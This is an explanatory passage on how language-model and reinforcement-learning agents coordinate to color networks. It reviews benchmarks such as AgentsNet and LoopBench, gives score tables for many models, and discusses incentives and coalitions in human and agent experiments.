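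Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can take the place of the people. In *AGENTSNET*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) put a copy of the same model at each node and gave the copies five kinds of task, including coloring. They told each agent its own name, its neighbors' names, the number of agents and the number of rounds. In every round, all agents wrote to their neighbors at the same time, and the messages arrived in the next round. At the end, each agent had to name its group, which was its color.

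There were Δ + 1 groups, as many as the Frugal rule needs. Networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents had 4, 5 and 6 rounds, respectively. The agents' different names already broke the symmetry between them. If there were enough rounds for messages to cross the whole network, the agents could have shared a complete map. Each could then have gone through the names in alphabetical order and given each agent the first group not taken by a neighbor, and all would have reached the same coloring.

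A trial counted as solved only if the whole coloring was proper. Grötschla and colleagues also reported the share of edges without a conflict:

| Model | Coloring trials solved | Edges without a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 53% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 86% |
| o4-mini | 22% | 71% |
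| Llama 4 Scout | 21% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5% | 58% |

The scores in the second column look better than they are because random choice also scores well. With k colors, it leaves an average of 1 − 1/k of the edges without a conflict. Every network in the test allowed at least three colors, so random choice would average at least 67%. GPT-4.1 mini scored lower than that, which suggests that neighboring agents tended to pick the same group.

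These models came out in 2024 and the first half of 2025, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

Success generally fell as networks grew. In a separate test with networks of 20 to 100 agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved almost none of the problems with 100 agents. Some decline is inevitable because scoring is all-or-nothing. If each agent independently had a 99% chance of avoiding mistakes, a network of 16 would succeed 85% of the time and a network of 100 only 37%.

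In the transcript of one failed coloring trial with Gemini 2.5 Pro, several neighbors proposed group 2, noticed the clash, and then nearly all proposed group 3. Two of the agents told each other that the delay between messages was causing the confusion. This is the same loop as on the triangle, where all three access points keep moving to the empty channel together. In other failed trials, agents agreed on a plan too late to carry it out, or followed a plan without telling anyone about it.

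Some agents found useful methods. One o4-mini agent asked its neighbors for priority numbers so that they could choose in order, and at least one neighbor worked out the purpose without an explanation. But several agents later switched away from the groups they had announced. In a trial with eight Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, one agent noticed that two of its neighbors, who were also neighbors of each other, had both proposed group 4, and it warned them.

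Agents generally believed what their neighbors told them. In a task about choosing coordinators, one o4-mini agent wrongly announced in the last round that the other three had no links to each other. Two of them accepted this, although they had previously agreed on the correct structure, and the group failed.

### Rings where one conflict must remain

*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in rings of 3, 5 and 11 that had only two colors and couldn't exchange messages. Two colors can't alternate all the way around a ring of odd length, so the best possible coloring has one conflict.

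If identical agents without any randomness all start on the same color, they keep switching together, like the three access points on the triangle. This also happens on rings with an even number of agents. But on these rings, agents that break the symmetry can find a proper coloring, and then none of them has a reason to switch. On an odd ring, two neighbors have to share a color, and if they keep trying to avoid the conflict, they disturb the others.

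The language-model agents were not strictly identical, since each had an ID number and their answers were partly random. Each saw its own and its neighbors' past colors and could write itself private notes for the next step. Parsaee and colleagues ran each setting five times, for 15 steps each time. Their main score was 100% if the ring had only one conflict throughout and 0% if the number of conflicts never fell below its starting value.

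| Agents | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 72.5% | 57.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.2% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Random choice | 68.8% | 54.4% | 50.0% |
| Simple rule, with a 30% chance of updating at each step | 75.0% | 80.0% | 83.2% |

On the two smaller rings, o3 scored only slightly better than random choice. These rings are an easy test. On the triangle, for example, six of the eight colorings have just one conflict, the fewest possible. o3's advantage was that it kept a good coloring once it found one. The number of conflicts rose in about 1% or fewer of its steps, compared with 13% to 33% for random choice. GPT-4.1 Nano stayed in the loop almost all the time, and GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini also failed to escape it.

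The o3 agents' notes show how they stopped switching colors back and forth. They first planned to choose a color their neighbors weren't using. After a few rounds of switching, some added a rule to wait one turn before reacting to a conflict. Waiting works only if the agents don't all do it at the same time. In one run on the ring of five, three agents waited while the other two switched, and one step later a single conflict remained.

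In smaller trials on the triangle, GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, also got down to one conflict. A GPT-5.1 agent proposed that the agent with the smallest ID switch while the others stay, which breaks the symmetry without randomness. Parsaee and colleagues also copied the notes from a successful o3 run into the instructions for o3-mini, which then escaped the loop in two of three trials.

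### Giving agents parts of an algorithm

In *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how much of a plan a weaker model needs if it can follow one that it can't invent. They used the AgentsNet setup with 15 networks of 16 agents and varied the instructions. They took most of their guidance from a standard local algorithm, in which agents propose colors, settle clashes by priority, and then commit to a color. The algorithm has a main procedure and several helper functions, such as one for proposing a color.

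For a harder task with only three colors, they also tried a backtracking search, in which the agents choose in a fixed order and undo earlier choices when they reach a dead end.

The table gives the average error for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. The error is ln(1 + c²), where c is the number of conflicts, so one conflict gives 0.69, two give 1.61 and three give 2.30. With three colors, c is only the number of conflicts beyond the unavoidable minimum.

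| What the agents received | Δ + 1 colors, local algorithm | Three colors, local algorithm | Three colors, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 1.99 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Helper functions described in words | 0.55 | 1.92 | 3.15 |
| Helper functions as pseudocode | 0.34 | 1.56 | 2.02 |
| Main procedure as pseudocode | 1.05 | 2.49 | 3.47 |
| Everything as pseudocode | 0.76 | 1.89 | 2.38 |

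With Δ + 1 colors, every kind of guidance helped, and the helper functions helped most. The improvement from 1.99 to 0.34 is far larger than the statistical uncertainty, but the difference between 0.34 and 0.76 is not, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that the complete algorithm is worse for coloring than parts of it. With three colors, the gains were smaller, and the backtracking search did not clearly help.

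Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, improved with every kind of guidance, while Qwen 2.5 7B, also from 2024, hardly changed. An ordinary program that ran the local algorithm directly colored every network properly when it had Δ + 1 colors. For a task this precisely defined, a language model is less reliable than a short program and has no advantage over it.

### Who can talk to whom

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, kept the model fixed and changed the links among 4 to 100 agents. They used the tasks from AgentsNet, where agents exchange messages with the same neighbors whose colors they must differ from, so changing the links also changes the coloring problem.

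With 100 agents, coloring scores were 98% in networks with mostly local links and a few shortcuts, 97% in networks with hubs, and 81% in networks that connect nearby points on a map. Agents also communicated the most in the map-like networks, using about 18 million *tokens* (the short pieces of text that models process), compared with 6 million in the networks with hubs.

These figures are compatible with the near-zero result for 100 agents in AgentsNet. Orogat and colleagues describe all-or-nothing scoring only for two other tasks, so partly correct colorings probably earn partial scores. High partial scores are easy to get in networks with hubs. If the largest hub has 19 neighbors, for example, the agents have 20 colors, and choosing at random would leave 95% of the edges without a conflict.

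When all agents had to agree on one value instead, they succeeded consistently only when every agent was linked to every other, which took three rounds at every network size. This makes sense, since a proper coloring depends only on neighbors while agreement involves the whole network. In AgentsNet, however, agents using five of the ten models agreed in at least 99% of trials on sparse networks with up to 16 agents.

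### Agents trained with a coloring reward

Language models already have general abilities when they start the task, whereas agents in *reinforcement learning* learn a behavior by trial and error from rewards. Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues (*Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained small neural networks this way on a version of coloring where an agent can hold several colors at once, like a device with several radios. The reward rises with the number of colors in use and falls with conflicts between neighbors.

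In a large network, it is hard to tell which agent deserves credit for a reward. If every agent learns from the total, its own contribution disappears among thousands of others. If it learns only from its own reward, it ignores the harm it does to its neighbors. Rashwan and colleagues instead let the credit for each reward spread through the network. The agents' values, written as a list V, are

V is the expected sum over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, … of Γ^(t+1) · R(t), where Γ = γ · A · D⁻¹.

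R(t) lists the agents' rewards at step t, and A records who influences whom, including each agent's influence on itself. D contains the number of agents that influence each agent, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Each multiplication by Γ splits the credit for a reward equally among the agents that influence its recipient and multiplies the total by γ.

Suppose the agents form a ring of at least five and γ = 0.9. If agent C earns a reward of 1 at step 0, C and its two neighbors each get a credit of 0.3. If C earns the reward one step later, C gets 0.27, its neighbors get 0.18 each, and the agents two steps away get 0.09 each. Distant agents get credit only for later rewards, which they have had time to influence. The average of all agents' values equals the value for the whole network.

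Agents trained this way did better on coloring than a simple greedy algorithm and agents that learned from their own rewards, their neighborhood's rewards or the total reward. Across the coloring task and two tasks about transmission power, they outperformed agents trained by the other methods by up to 11%. Agents trained on networks of 5,000 nodes still did best on networks of 10,000. During training, the system could use information from the whole network, but afterwards each agent relied only on local observations and messages from neighbors.

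### Selfish incentives and coalitions

The comparison with agents trained on their own rewards is one of the few in these studies that involve self-interest. Those agents did poorly in most settings, as expected when no agent takes into account the conflicts it causes for others. But they were learning programs trained by a particular method, so the comparison doesn't directly test how far an equilibrium falls short of the best coloring.

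Kearns and colleagues ran an experiment with people that was closer to the theory. In one session, every student received $5 whenever the group found a proper coloring. In the other, a student received $5 if no neighbor had the same color when the trial ended, regardless of the rest of the network. The second scheme matches the payoff in the network coloring game, with $5 in place of 1. The two schemes produced no noteworthy differences.

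This doesn't show that incentives are unimportant. Each scheme had only about 19 trials, spread over six networks. The students always had enough colors for everybody to win, so their interests hardly conflicted. Only the final coloring counted, so a student could create a color conflict for a few seconds without penalty, whereas an access point would lose data during that time. In a commentary on the bot study, the economist Gächter proposed testing how incentives for local and for global coordination change the results.

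The language-model experiments don't test selfish play, because all agents are instructed to solve the task together. The agents trust each other's messages, which helps when everybody is honest. A selfish agent could exploit this trust, for example by announcing a color it doesn't intend to use so that its neighbors leave another one free.

None of these experiments tested coalitions as the theory defines them. Kearns and colleagues ruled out communication in their main experiment. They had let neighbors discuss and negotiate freely in a class exercise in 2005, with largely similar results. The AgentsNet agents could also plan joint moves with their neighbors. But negotiation alone doesn't show whether a group would abandon a coloring that is good for the network when every member of the group gains by doing so, as the 16 agents in Gogoi's example would. The ring of four with channels 1,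 1, 2, 2 would allow a simpler first test. Experimenters would pay each person for every neighbor on a different channel, let pairs talk, and see whether two people swap channels.
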